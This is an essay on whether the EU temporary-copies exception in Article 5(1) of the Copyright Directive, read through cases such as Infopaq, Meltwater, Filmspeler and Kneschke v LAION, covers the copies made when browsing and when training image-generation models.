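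Sumption read the rule about deletion to mean that storage and deletion must follow automatically from the user's decision to start or stop the process, without a further decision. A company whose staff delete files by hand therefore fails the rule, even if they delete every file on the same day. A scheduled clean-up program that the company can switch off is a harder case. Deletion is automatic while the program runs, but the Danish courts also had to consider whether there was a risk that the file would stay in storage, and that risk is larger when the company has a reason to keep it.

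A copy that isn't transient may still be incidental. In the 2014 *Meltwater* case, excerpted in IPPT's *On-screen and cached copies when viewing a website* (2014), the court called the copies in a browser's cache incidental because they neither existed nor had a purpose independently of the browsing process. An incidental copy must still be temporary, and the browser normally overwrote the cached copies automatically, so the ruling is weak support for someone who deletes files by hand.

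### The process without the printer

The Danish Supreme Court then asked about a version of the process that stopped before the printing. The European Court of Justice answered in *Infopaq v DDF* (2012), the kind of order it issues when earlier rulings already make the answer clear.

The court began with the third condition, which has two parts. A copy is "integral" if the user makes it entirely within the technological process, and "essential" if the process could not work "correctly and efficiently" without it. The three remaining copies satisfied both parts, since software can't search a paper newspaper. A person started the process by putting pages into the scanner, but that did not matter because only deletion has to be free of human discretion.

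The publishers objected that people can write summaries without copying anything. The judges replied that the writing happens after the process, so it has no bearing on whether the process needs the copies. This favors users, because a court measures necessity against the process the user has chosen and doesn't ask whether the user could have reached the same goal with fewer copies or none. The word "efficiently" loosens the condition further, because a copy can be essential even if the process would still work, but less efficiently, without it.

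The order was less helpful about the file containing the eleven words. It did not revisit the first two conditions, so the 2009 ruling still governed them and the Danish courts still had to establish how Infopaq deleted that file. They had asked twice whether it mattered if the extract stayed in storage after the process ended, and the order does not answer directly. This omission matters because the judges said that the process ends when the software creates the file, and an employee can read the extract only after that. On a strict reading of the 2009 test, the file would have to be deleted as soon as it was created, before an employee could use it.

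### What counts as a lawful use

Under recital 33, a use is lawful if the owner has authorised it or if the law does not restrict it. The exception matters mainly in the second case, since someone with a licence rarely needs an exception.

The Directive gives authors control over reproduction, communication to the public and distribution, but not over reading. As Sumption put it, someone who reads a pirated book does not infringe copyright, though the person who sold it may.

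The "use" is the activity that the temporary copy serves, such as watching a film, rather than the copying itself. Article 2 restricts every unauthorised copy, so if the copying were the use, it would never be lawful without a licence and the exception would be pointless. A court therefore first identifies the activity and then asks whether it would need the owner's permission if it involved no copying.

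In the Premier League case, Karen Murphy used a Greek decoder to show football matches in her English pub without the rights owner's authority. The decoder's copies let viewers receive the broadcasts. The European Court of Justice found that neither EU nor British law restricted receiving a broadcast and watching it in private, so the copies served a lawful use even though the rights owner had not agreed to that use.

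In the same judgment, the court held that a publican who shows broadcasts to customers communicates them to the public, which requires permission. Sumption concluded that a use can be lawful for the purposes of Article 5(1) even when it infringes the right of communication to the public, because the exception concerns only reproduction. His conclusion fits the outcome for Murphy, but it goes further than the European judges, who wrote about reception "in private circles". It also looks too broad after *Filmspeler* (2017), in which they refused to apply the exception to streams from sites that offered films without permission.

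Sumption found further support in the Directive's history. In 1998 the Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, suggested that any reproduction amounting in effect to "consumption of the work" should be unlawful without the owner's permission, but the legislators did not adopt the suggestion.

Viewing a work is thus a fairly easy case. Analysing one is harder, and the closest ruling is the 2012 order. Infopaq's software searched articles automatically, which is a simple kind of analysis, but the European Court of Justice treated writing summaries as the relevant use. EU legislation did not restrict that use, and both sides accepted that Danish law did not either. The order therefore establishes that someone may make temporary copies for an automated analysis that serves a lawful use. The judges did not have to decide whether the analysis would have been a lawful use by itself.

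The best argument that Article 5(1) covers copies made for text analysis is a comparison with doing the analysis by hand. A researcher who reads a newspaper and counts how often it mentions TDC doesn't reproduce, communicate or distribute anything. If software does the counting, the only legal difference is that it needs to make copies, and Article 5(1) exists to deal with copies of that sort.

An owner could answer that viewing and summarising both involve a person reading the work, whereas a program may gather statistics without anyone reading it. An owner could also argue that this definition of lawful use is too wide for a condition that judges must read strictly, because almost any activity would qualify unless it involved another restricted act, such as publication. Both arguments have some force, but the Directive does not require that a person read or enjoy the work. According to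 the preamble to the 2019 copyright directive, Article 5(1) can also cover some text and data mining, which would make little sense if analysis could never be a lawful use. Analysis can therefore probably be a lawful use, and an owner has a better chance of showing that the other conditions are not met.

One of these is the word "sole". In 2012 the judges saw no evidence that Infopaq intended the extracts for any other use. If it had also kept the text files to build a searchable archive, the files would have had a second purpose, and Infopaq could not have relied on the summaries to justify them.

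### Profit from the use and profit from the copy

A temporary copy can have economic value and still meet the fifth condition. In the Premier League case, the European Court of Justice accepted that access to a valuable work always has economic significance, and asked whether the copies had any value beyond that of receiving the broadcast. It found that they did not, because they were an inseparable part of reception and viewers might not know they existed.

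Infopaq's copies had a more obvious financial benefit because they saved staff time. The European Court of Justice held that such savings do not count against the user if they arise only in the course of the lawful use. Suppose a summary cost Infopaq 100 kroner when an employee found the article by reading and 40 kroner when the software found it. The 60 kroner saved would not count against Infopaq. But if it sold the text files to a rival monitoring company for 10 kroner each, it would profit from the temporary copies themselves, and they would lose the exemption.

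The judges reasoned that a copy also falls outside the exception if the work is changed, because the copy then serves the use of something different. Infopaq converted images of pages into text and extracted eleven words from whole articles. The judges did not treat either step as a problem, though they formally left the Danish courts to check that nothing had been modified. A change of format is therefore presumably harmless, but the order gives no test for distinguishing it from a real modification.

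Whether a copy meets this condition depends heavily on how the court defines the lawful use. Sumption summarised the rule as allowing no value beyond that of "digitally transmitting or viewing the material". That suits television and web pages, but not Infopaq, which made its money by selling summaries of newspaper articles. If viewing were always the baseline, Infopaq's process would have failed. The 2012 order instead treated drafting the summaries as the lawful use, so the profits from it were not "independent". A broad definition of the lawful use therefore makes the fifth condition much easier to satisfy.

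### The three-step test

Article 5(5) adds a general limit, known as the three-step test. An exception applies only in special cases, and only if the copying doesn't interfere with the normal ways of exploiting the work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. The test derives from the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which lets countries create exceptions within similar limits.

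In 2012 the European Court of Justice held that copies which meet all five conditions of Article 5(1) do not conflict with normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudice the owner. Article 5(5) reads like a sixth condition, and if it were one, owners could have tried to show that a use cost them sales or licence fees even though every copy was brief and automatic. Sumption admitted that the court's position "may at first sight seem odd", because Article 5(5) then seems to add nothing. He explained that the legislators had already applied the Berne limits when they drafted Article 5(1), so Article 5(5) still serves as a reason to read the five conditions narrowly.

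That point may not be settled. According to the extracts published by IPPT, the court gave separate reasons under Article 5(5) when it considered web browsing in 2014. One was that website publishers must already have the owners' authorisation to put works online. Recital 44 also provides that exceptions may have to be "even more limited when it comes to certain new uses". If a use that nobody had in mind in 2001 harmed an owner's market, the owner could ask the court to apply the three steps separately again, although the 2012 order would be a considerable obstacle.

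## Viewing an image on the web, and how far the analogy goes

When someone opens the photographer's web page, several machines copy her lighthouse picture. Routers and servers hold it briefly as they pass it along. The reader's computer loads it into memory and shows it on the screen until the reader leaves the page. The browser usually also saves a copy in its cache on the hard disk, where it stays until newer content replaces it. How soon this happens depends on the cache's size and how much the reader browses.

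As Sumption observed, a programmer could build a browser without a cache, but the internet could not handle the traffic if everyone's browser lacked one. He also knew that experts can sometimes recover deleted files, but ignored this because ordinary users don't. It mattered to him that people who view a page without downloading or printing it mean to look at it, not copy it, and that the copies are made only because they use a computer to do so.

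Judges have had three explanations for why viewing an image on the web is lawful: the European temporary-copies exception, American fair use, and the owner's implied permission. Some of these explanations apply better to AI training than others.

### Meltwater and its customers

The leading European case, like *Infopaq*, is about press monitoring. Meltwater's software indexed the words on newspaper websites and searched the index for customers' keywords. For each match, the customer received a report with the headline as a link, the opening words of the article, and the keyword with a few words on either side. The Newspaper Licensing Agency (NLA), which licenses newspaper content for British publishers, argued that both Meltwater and its customers needed permission.

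Meltwater agreed to take a licence. Both sides also accepted that its customers needed one for as long as Meltwater emailed them the reports, because an email stays on the customer's hard drive until the customer deletes it. That left the question of whether customers would still need a licence if they only read the reports on Meltwater's website.

The High Court and the Court of Appeal thought that viewing a web page without a licence could infringe copyright. The High Court judge reasoned that a customer who opens a page chooses to make the copy, and that what she sees is the end result of the technical process, not part of it. On this view, the exception for temporary copies could never cover unlicensed browsing. Graham Smith (2013), in *Does copyright control browsing?*, argued that the problem began earlier, when the law accepted that short-lived copies in computer memory were copies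 and so accidentally gave copyright owners potential control over everything people do with a computer.

In April 2013 the UK Supreme Court disagreed with the lower courts. It held that readers met the conditions on lawful use and economic significance, and referred the other three conditions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) because the answer affected millions of people across the EU. The CJEU's *Public Relations Consultants Association Ltd v Newspaper Licensing Agency Ltd and Others* (2014), usually called *Meltwater*, confirmed that readers need no licence.

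| Condition | Copy on the screen | Copy in the cache | Which court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | The computer deletes it when the reader leaves the page | Newer content normally replaces it | CJEU |
| Transient or incidental | Transient | Incidental | CJEU |
| Integral and essential part of a technological process | Browsers can't show a page without it | Browsing would be considerably less efficient without it | CJEU |
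| Sole purpose is a lawful use | Viewing needs no permission | Viewing needs no permission | UK Supreme Court |
| No independent economic significance | Its only value to the reader lies in reading the page | Its only value to the reader lies in reading the page | UK Supreme Court |

Sumption considered the cached copy transient because it lasts no longer than the ordinary processes of using the internet. The CJEU accepted that the copy outlasts the visit and called it incidental instead, because it has no existence or purpose apart from browsing. A developer whose copies outlast the step that needs them would have to show that they have no existence or purpose apart from training. That is difficult to show for a stored dataset, which the developer builds before the training run and can reuse for other purposes.

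The CJEU did not rule on lawful use because the Supreme Court had not asked about it. This makes the ruling harder to extend to training, where much of the dispute is whether the use is lawful. The court's reasons under the three-step test are also closely tied to reading. It held that the copies were a special case because browsers created them only for viewing, and that viewing was a normal way to exploit a work on a website.

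The question before the court concerned copies "made by an end-user in the course of viewing a website". 5RB, a set of barristers' chambers, noted that the CJEU did not address readers who download, print or store the material, and thought the exception's conditions suggest it doesn't cover them.

None of this concerned Meltwater's own copying. Its software went through newspaper sites and built an index, so Meltwater resembles an AI developer much more than its customers do. Sumption pointed out that, despite the exception, Meltwater still needed a licence to upload copyright material to its website or make other non-temporary copies. He thought Meltwater's fee would very likely go up if its customers no longer needed licences, because its own licence would be worth more. He preferred this to collecting tiny sums from each reader.

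Copyright owners can fairly cite these remarks against developers who cite the rest of the judgment. But the case doesn't establish that automated indexing requires a licence, because Meltwater had agreed to take one and neither court had to decide whether it needed one.

### Browser caches in American law

Perfect 10 sold photographs of nude models to subscribers. Other websites posted the photographs without permission, and Google's image search showed small versions of them and linked to the full-size pictures. Perfect 10 wanted to hold Google responsible for infringement by its users, so it first had to show that they had infringed. It argued, among other things, that users infringed automatically when their browsers cached full-size pictures from the infringing sites.

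In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007), the Ninth Circuit concluded that caching by users' browsers was fair use even if it could otherwise infringe. The court reasoned that a browser copies automatically in the background to help an individual use the internet, and copies no more than it needs. The caching had a minimal effect on Perfect 10 and a considerable public benefit. The trial judge, whose reasoning the court adopted, had also called the caching noncommercial. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the court was deciding whether Perfect 10 was likely to win at trial. It did not decide whether a cached file is a "copy".

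Perfect 10 also alleged that some users had deliberately stored the full-size pictures on their computers. The Ninth Circuit rejected this claim for lack of evidence, without suggesting that such storage would have been fair use. A training dataset seems closer to pictures stored this way than to a cache.

Google had to justify its own copies separately and could not rely on its users' defence, just as Meltwater could not rely on its customers' right to read. The judges applied all four fair use factors to the thumbnails on Google's servers and found them fair, largely because a search engine uses a picture to direct people to information.

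### Permission from posting

An implied licence is permission that a court infers from someone's conduct. The photographer put her lighthouse photo on a public page knowing that visitors can't see it unless their browsers copy it, so she has in effect agreed to those copies. This is probably how most people would explain why browsing is lawful.

The doctrine can apply to more than individual readers. The Congressional Research Service's *Internet Search Engines* describes *Field v. Google*, in which a district court held that Google did not infringe by showing users its cached copies of web content. Blake Field, who wrote the content, knew that a tag in his pages' code would have stopped Google from showing the copies, and the judge treated his decision to leave it out as permission.

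Some people in the AI industry have claimed much more. giovanh quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as saying of content on the open web that "anyone can copy it, recreate with it, reproduce with it", and that this has been the understanding since the 1990s. giovanh defends training but calls this claim wrong. Someone who posts a picture accepts that strangers will look at it, but that doesn't give them permission to print it on mugs.

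Permission to train falls somewhere between permission to view an image and permission to print it on mugs, and the date the image was posted probably matters. Someone who posted a photograph in 2012 could hardly have agreed to the training of image generators, because nobody offered them then. A person who posts one today without a widely recognised opt-out signal is closer to Field's position, but a developer would find it hard to prove this for each picture in a dataset of billions.

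An implied licence also doesn't cover all browsing. If a stranger reposts the lighthouse image on a wallpaper site, the stranger can't license it, so visitors to that site must rely on a copyright exception or fair use.

### The argument and its reductio

Browsers copy whole works without the owner's express permission, and the law allows it. On this analogy, training is similar because it also loads works into memory briefly, for a purpose that copyright doesn't reserve to the owner. If there is no relevant difference between the two, the law should allow training as well.

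Defenders can also argue that treating training as infringement merely because a machine loads a work into memory without a licence leads to an absurd result. Every browser does the same, so everyone who uses the web would be infringing copyright all day. Sumption used this kind of reasoning against the lower courts, whose ruling, he wrote, would make "infringers of many millions of ordinary users".

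This argument works against the claim that every unlicensed copy in memory infringes. But copyright owners usually make a weaker claim, that every copy needs either permission or its own defence. Browsing has a defence in Article 5(1), which Sumption himself described as authorising copying that would otherwise infringe. The absurd result therefore shows that the law needs some rule to protect readers. Whether the same rule protects developers depends on how training differs from reading, and on which of those differences matter under the rule.

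### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a crawler opens the photographer's page to work out the average colour of the lighthouse picture, records it as three numbers and discards the picture, all without anyone looking at it. A court would be very unlikely to find infringement, because a photographer can't own an average colour and the copy disappears as quickly as a reader's would. If the lack of a human viewer were enough to make the copy unlawful, software that checks websites for broken images would infringe too.

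The colour record takes up three bytes, about twice the model's average share per training picture, so the model's small size can't be what makes training different from, or similar to, harmless measurement. A more important difference is that a model can produce a lighthouse picture that a customer might use instead of buying the photographer's, which a list of average colours can't do. That matters for fair use and possibly for independent economic significance, but it has little to do with how briefly the machine held the picture.

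Sumption thought that the temporary-copies exception distinguishes using a computer to view material from using one to record it. Batch copies fit neither description well, because nobody views them and the GPU doesn't keep them as a record. The stored dataset is clearly a recording, since its copies are, in Sumption's words, "as permanent as he chooses to make them".

On duration alone, the batch copy has a stronger case for being transient than the browser's cached copy, because it lasts about a second, while a cached picture can easily last for days.

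A reader might make her cache so large that the lighthouse picture stays on her disk for a year. The NLA raised a similar example, and Sumption replied that enlarging a cache merely prolongs a process that remains automatic. But he also said that courts should judge browsing by the normal operation of a computer, and keeping a cached picture for a year is unusual. The reader would probably still be safe if she enlarged the cache to make pages load faster. If she did it to build up a collection of lighthouse pictures, the same copies would have a purpose apart from browsing and would no longer be incidental.

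A developer who relabelled its dataset as a cache would face the same objection, because it wants the pictures so that it can train on them later. Deletion also wouldn't be automatic, unlike when a reader leaves a page. Files on Amazon S3 remain there after the training run stops unless someone has set up the system to delete them.

A developer could try to avoid these problems by writing a script that opens one web page after another in an ordinary browser, with the training program taking each image straight from the browser's memory. The developer saves no files, and the browser clears its cache as usual. The copies then last as long as they would in ordinary browsing and are deleted in the same way, so the only remaining differences are in purpose, scale and result.

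This would be a much better case than Stability's, but using a browser adds very little to it. The training program still has to make its own resized copy for the GPU. Nobody is viewing the website, so the developer would have to argue that the lawful use is analysis. If that argument succeeds, it succeeds equally well for a purpose-built downloader that deletes its files just as promptly. Having a person view the pages would protect the copies that let her see them, but not the additional copy the program makes.

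The number of copies doesn't clearly favour either side. If a million people view the lighthouse picture online, their computers make at least a million copies of it. Stable Diffusion's high-resolution training stage loaded each picture 2.3 times on average. Article 5(1) doesn't limit how many exempt copies people may make, so a developer can't lose simply because it made billions of them.

The developer differs from a person browsing the web in how many works a single user goes through. Stable Diffusion's training involved 2.4 billion image loadings and took about 24 days. A person looking at one picture per second, without sleeping, would need about 76 years to view that many. A copyright owner can argue that the law left viewing unrestricted because it assumed people would view works at a human pace. That argument gives legislators a reason to reconsider the law, but it is harder to base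 on the conditions of the existing exception. It has a better chance under the three-step test or fair use, where judges can consider the combined effect on a market.

### When the source is unlawful

Jack Wullems sold a media player called the Filmspeler in the Netherlands. He had installed add-ons that linked to streaming sites, including some that offered films without the owners' consent, and he advertised this as an attraction. Brein, a Dutch foundation that protects copyright holders, sued him. One question was whether Article 5(1) covered the temporary copies the player made while someone watched a film.

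In *Brein v Filmspeler* (2017), the CJEU held that the exception did not cover temporary copies made by streaming from a third party's site without the owner's consent, although they were technically similar to the copies in Karen Murphy's satellite decoder, which it did cover. The court found that buyers of the player, as a rule, watched the unauthorised films deliberately and "in full knowledge of the circumstances", and that such viewing would usually reduce lawful transactions.

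In 2012 the CJEU treated the three-step test as satisfied once a copy met the five conditions. In *Filmspeler* it used the test earlier, to help decide whether the viewing was a lawful use. Owners can therefore argue that lost sales bear on the lawful-use condition, which had seemed to be about what the law restricts. Photographers who sell licences for training could say that unlicensed training also reduces lawful transactions. A developer would reply that this is circular, because nobody loses a licence fee unless the law requires a licence.

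*Filmspeler* also affects how far *Meltwater* protects readers. SCL's *CJEU Judgment* (2014) took *Meltwater* to cover viewing "a legally published web page", while 5RB wrote that browsing without the owner's permission doesn't infringe. SCL's reading now looks safer, though it may be too narrow. *Filmspeler* relied heavily on what the viewers knew, and someone who comes across the reposted lighthouse by accident doesn't know it is unauthorised. A heading in the CJEU's press release, *The sale of a multimedia player* (2017), says that temporary copies "obtained by streaming" are not exempt, but the ruling is limited to unauthorised streams.

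A developer that downloads images from LAION's links falls between the accidental visitor and the Filmspeler buyer. It doesn't know that this lighthouse image is a repost, but it must know that a list of billions of links includes many reposts. The CJEU hasn't decided whether such general knowledge is enough. When it decides the separate question of whether posting a link communicates a work to the public, it presumes that people who post links for profit have checked that the material is lawful. If it applied that presumption here, a commercial developer could hardly plead ignorance. A company that takes books from a known pirate library is in a worse position, and giovanh agrees that the argument from viewing doesn't help it, because the viewing has to be lawful first.

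American law is more lenient toward people who view images online. The images in *Perfect 10* came from infringing sites, but the Ninth Circuit still found that caching them was fair use, without considering whether users knew they were infringing copies.

### Terms of use and opt-outs

Whether the photographer can refuse depends on the copier's justification. If the copier relies on an implied licence, a clear notice defeats it. In October 2024, Penguin Random House announced a notice for its books forbidding their use "for the purpose of training artificial intelligence technologies or systems", as giovanh quotes it. Nobody could infer permission to train from a book that carries this notice.

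The same notice has no obvious effect under Article 5(1), which contains no opt-out and can cover a use the owner never agreed to. The notice also cites the general text and data mining exception, under which an opt-out can be decisive. The owner's refusal is not a separate factor in fair use.

A website's terms may also forbid scraping. A developer that has accepted those terms and scrapes the site anyway may be liable for breach of contract, even if copyright law permits the copying. People who only view the site rarely face this problem, because few website owners want to forbid viewing.

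### The comparison with human learning

Many defenders of training also compare it with learning. giovanh points out that copyright reserves a short list of acts to the owner, and that people may do anything else with a work they can lawfully see. Learning isn't on the list, and it can't be separated from viewing, because an owner can't show people a picture and forbid them to learn from it. The EFF argues that it is no more illegal for a model to learn a style from existing work than for an artist to do so in a class.

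The point about style is right, within limits. Suppose a painter opens the lighthouse picture in her browser, studies the light for an hour, and then sells paintings in the same style. Her cached copy was lawful, and making money from what she learned doesn't change that. If a painting reproduces too much of the photograph itself, the photographer can sue over the painting. This helps developers, because a commercial result doesn't automatically make the temporary copy behind it unlawful.

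In *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (2024), the law professor Robert Brauneis argues that the comparison still fails. Reading, watching and listening fall outside the copyright owner's exclusive rights. When the painter remembers the lighthouse, she makes no copy in law, so she needs no exception. But a developer can't train a model without making copies in law, and needs an exception or defence for each one.

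Defenders reply that the painter's computer made copies too, and that the law excused them so that she could learn from the picture. This is true, but Sumption's explanation of why the law excuses them limits the reply. He wrote that Article 5(1) treats viewing on the internet in the same way as viewing on paper. The painter could have learned from a print without copying it, and the exception preserves that freedom when she uses a screen. A word-counting program also has a paper equivalent, since a researcher could count the words by hand. A training run has one only in theory, because no one could in practice train Stable Diffusion from 2.3 billion paper prints.

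Brauneis makes the related argument that the boundaries of the exclusive rights presuppose limits on human memory and cognition that models don't share. The law could leave reading unrestricted because a reader forgets most of a book and can write only so many of her own. This seems a persuasive account of why the rule made sense, although a judge applying the statute might reply that Congress left reading unrestricted without mentioning memory.

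Brauneis also denies that people learn for free. Human authors usually pay, directly or indirectly, for most of the works they learn from, for instance through a purchase, a shared library copy or advertising. A student who copies a whole textbook isn't automatically immune just because she did it to learn. Some scholars, such as Matthew Sag and Oren Bracha, defend training as a "non-expressive use". Brauneis replies that if this means a use that doesn't end in an infringing output, it describes nearly all human study too, and fair use would have to cover all copying done to learn. This is probably his best argument, because even if we accept the comparison between training and human learning, it leads to a much less generous rule than its defenders expect.

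Brauneis also argues, less convincingly, that computers differ fundamentally from human readers because they feel no pleasure or displeasure at a work and can't remember or act on such feelings. The difference is real, but it is unclear why it should count against developers. A machine that can't enjoy a photograph doesn't take the place of someone who would have paid to enjoy it. He responds that copyright protects the educational value of works as well as their entertainment value, which brings the argument back to whether learners must pay.

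In *Fair Learning* (2020), Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey defended much of machine learning as fair use but were more hesitant about generative models. Brauneis quotes their view that the fair use question "can—and should—become much tougher" when a system learns to write songs in the style of Ariana Grande.

Painters often save the images they look at. Suppose this one saves the lighthouse photograph to a folder of reference pictures and returns to it for years. She has now made a lasting copy, so the rule about caches no longer protects her. European countries may exempt copies that individuals make for private, non-commercial ends, but a painter who sells her work can't safely rely on that, and a company can't rely on it at all. Photographers rarely sue over such folders, mostly because they never find out about them. The folder is the closest human equivalent of a training dataset. The painter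 needs permission or a defence for keeping it, even though she may learn freely from the pictures in it.

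## Training copies tested against the European exception

Article 5(1) applies to each copy separately. If a developer's pipeline makes six kinds of copy and the article covers only five, the developer still needs permission or another exception for the sixth. In Infopaq, the printed extract was a copy that the article did not cover.

The table below shows roughly how the five conditions apply to a pipeline like Stable Diffusion's. It leaves out the weights because developers keep them.

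| Copy | Temporary | Transient or incidental | Integral and essential | Sole purpose is a lawful use | No independent economic significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's copy for scoring | Yes | Disputed; a German court held that it was neither | Probably | Probably, if the source was lawful | Probably |
| Original file, before resizing | Yes | Probably transient | Yes | Doubtful, since it exists to produce the stored copy | Probably |
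| Stored dataset | Doubtful | Almost certainly neither | Only in part | Doubtful if the developer wants it for later models too | Fails if the developer can sell or reuse it |
| Working copy on fast disks | Yes | Depends on what deletes it | Probably | Disputed | Disputed |
| Batch copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Latent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |

### From the batch back to the dataset

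The batch copy fits the exception best and meets its first three conditions. It is temporary because it lasts about a second, transient because the next batch overwrites it automatically, and an integral and essential part of a technological process because a processor can't calculate anything from an image it doesn't hold.

Whether the batch copying serves a lawful use depends on what that use is. A developer would say it is analysing pictures or building a model, and neither activity is reserved to the copyright owner. The owner would look at the result of the process. If the finished weights contain a copy of the lighthouse picture, they are like Infopaq's printout, and the batch copies helped to make a lasting copy that needed permission. If the weights hold only general patterns, the process is closer to counting words.

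The fifth condition, that the copy have no independent economic significance, raises a similar problem. Nobody could sell a picture that a GPU holds for 0.9 seconds, so all of the batch copy's value comes from training. If training a model is the lawful use, the developer's income from the model is no more "independent" than Infopaq's income from its summaries. A copyright owner would argue that the lawful use is only the analysis, and that the model is a separate product the copies made possible. The 2012 *Infopaq* order favours the developer's broader definition.

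The latent is harder to fit within the exception, because the program shrinks the picture and adds noise to it, and the exception doesn't cover a changed work. But nobody uses the noisy version as a picture, and a court would probably treat the latent as a change of format, like Infopaq's conversion of page images into text.

Whether a working copy on fast disks is transient may depend on how it is deleted. If the training software clears the disk automatically when the run ends, the copy resembles the text files in Infopaq. If an engineer clears it the following week, the copy isn't transient, and the developer has to argue that it was incidental.

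The stored dataset has the weakest claim to the exception. A developer could try to bring it within the exception by programming the system to delete everything at the end of the run and treating the whole 24 days as one technological process. This argument has some chance because *Infopaq* set no time limit, but the judgment did tie how long each copy may be kept to that copy's own function. Stable Diffusion's first high-resolution stage loaded 170 million pictures about 2.3 times each on average. If the software worked through the whole set before starting again, it needed only about 57 million of them for a third pass. The other 113 million had no function left in that stage after the second pass, and a strict court would expect the program to have deleted them by then.

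The copies made at the previous stage are even harder to defend. Stability apparently stored the English set in full, but training never loaded most of it, and a copy that a process never uses can hardly be essential to that process. The developer's best answer is that random selection needs a large pool to draw from. This is an argument about efficiency, which counts under the third condition but not the second.

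The stored dataset's failure to meet the exception also affects a copy that lasts only seconds. The download tool holds the original file only long enough to save a resized version. If the saved version needs a licence that the developer doesn't have, the tool copied the original file for an unlawful purpose, however quickly it discarded that copy.

### Recital 9 and the case for exemption

The legislators gave developers some support in Recital 9 of the 2019 copyright directive. The recital accepts that some text and data mining involves no reproduction, and that some involves only reproductions that Article 5(1) already exempts. It states that Article 5(1) "should continue to apply" to the second kind.

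This confirms that analysis can be a lawful use. It also stops owners from arguing that the 2019 mining exceptions replaced Article 5(1) for this kind of activity, as a specific law often displaces a general one. Training fits the directive's definition of mining fairly easily, since the wording Szpunar quotes covers "any automated analytical technique" for generating information from text and data.

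A developer would therefore have the strongest case for exemption if it streamed pictures from sites that lawfully display them, never built a dataset, and found nothing memorised in the finished model. Based on the wording of the five conditions and the 2012 order, such a developer should have a good chance of qualifying.

Copyright owners can cite the same directive in reply. A recital helps to interpret an article but can't extend it, and recital 9 states only that "instances" of exempt mining can exist. Recital 18 states that people who mine texts face legal uncertainty, particularly where their copies don't meet all the conditions of Article 5(1). The legislators created the general mining exception in Article 4 partly for that reason. They would hardly have needed that exception, with its rules on opt-outs and on keeping copies, if they had thought that Article 5(1) covered ordinary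 mining.

This argument from Article 4 is strong. It suggests that the temporary-copies exception covers only marginal cases of mining, such as a program that counts words as it streams pages, and that most projects need Article 4. Stability's pipeline, which stored every image on Amazon S3, is one of those projects.

### LAION's download in the German courts

In the case that comes closest to testing these arguments, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION after finding one of his pictures in its dataset. LAION had downloaded the picture from a photo agency's website in 2021, compared it with its caption and discarded it. According to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2*, LAION defended the download on three grounds: it was a temporary copy, it was text and data mining, and Kneschke had implicitly consented.

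In September 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court rejected the argument that LAION's copying fell under the temporary copies exception in section 44a of the German Copyright Act, the national version of Article 5(1), even though LAION had no use for a file once it had scored it. Bird & Bird's *Long-awaited German judgment by the District Court of Hamburg (Kneschke v. LAION)* notes that the court discussed this exception in detail.

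LAION said that its software had deleted the files automatically during the analysis. The judges held that the copy was still not transient, because the deletion resulted only from LAION's deliberate programming of the process. They also held that the copy was not incidental, because LAION had downloaded the picture on purpose to analyse it. The download was therefore a separate act of acquisition before the analysis, not a by-product of it.

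The reasoning on "incidental" is persuasive. A browser's cache fills up while someone reads, whereas LAION sent some 300 machines to collect pictures.

The reasoning on "transient" is weaker. Somebody had also programmed Infopaq's software to delete its page images, yet the European Court of Justice thought those copies might be transient. If a programmed deletion counted as a human decision, hardly any software could make a transient copy. The Hamburg judges may have meant something narrower, that LAION both wrote the program and used the files, so it could have changed the program whenever it liked. That is closer to the concern in *Infopaq* about leaving deletion to the user. But LAION had little reason to keep billions of pictures it had already scored. A safer reason to reject the defence was that LAION hadn't shown how long it kept them.

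The narrower version would matter to developers too, since they write their own training programs. A developer could reply that it has no real choice about batch copies. A GPU can't hold 2.4 billion pictures at once, so any program that trains on them has to overwrite earlier batches.

LAION won anyway. The Regional Court accepted that LAION had copied the picture but applied the text and data mining exception for research organisations. Kneschke objected that companies were using the dataset commercially, but the judges thought this irrelevant because LAION gave the dataset away free.

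The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court, the appeal court in Hamburg, dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025. Its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht*, describes building the dataset as a methodical and verifiable step towards later knowledge, and therefore as applied research. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* reports that the court also went further than the lower court, holding that the general mining exception in Article 4 covered the download too, so LAION would have won even if it were not a research organisation.

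The Hamburg appeal ruling is narrower than the title of Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* suggests. According to Mondaq's *Text and data mining for AI training*, the appeal judges expressly confined their reasoning to steps taken before training and avoided the question of training itself. LAION's success therefore doesn't settle whether Stability could store the same picture and train on it. The ruling also isn't final, because the judges allowed a further appeal. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending before the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

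### Like Company and the dolphins

The EU's highest court has a case that directly concerns training, although its facts are a poor fit for that question. In July 2023, Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, published an article about a singer, Kozsó, who dreamed of bringing freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that someone later asked the Gemini chatbot to summarise the article. The summary included a special pool, with its measurements, that wasn't in the article.

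Like Company bases its claim on the press publishers' right rather than on copyright in its articles. This right, created in 2019, gives publishers control over how internet services use their publications online. The claim covers both training and Gemini's answers. The Budapest court's four questions include whether training counts as reproduction when it rests on "the observation and matching of patterns", and whether Article 4 would permit it. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* calls the link between the Article 4 question and the facts "spurious at best".

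Google's alternative defences include the temporary-copies exception. At the hearing in March 2026, the judges also heard from the European Commission and several member states, according to Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU*, a notice about Google's lawyers. In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, Guadamuz (2026) found one of Szpunar's lines of questioning "particularly problematic". The dichotomy in his title is the usual practice of judging the copies that go into a model separately from the answers that come out.

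In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar advises the court to declare the questions about training inadmissible, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the publishers' right covers. He still gives his views on training for completeness, but warns that some are provisional.

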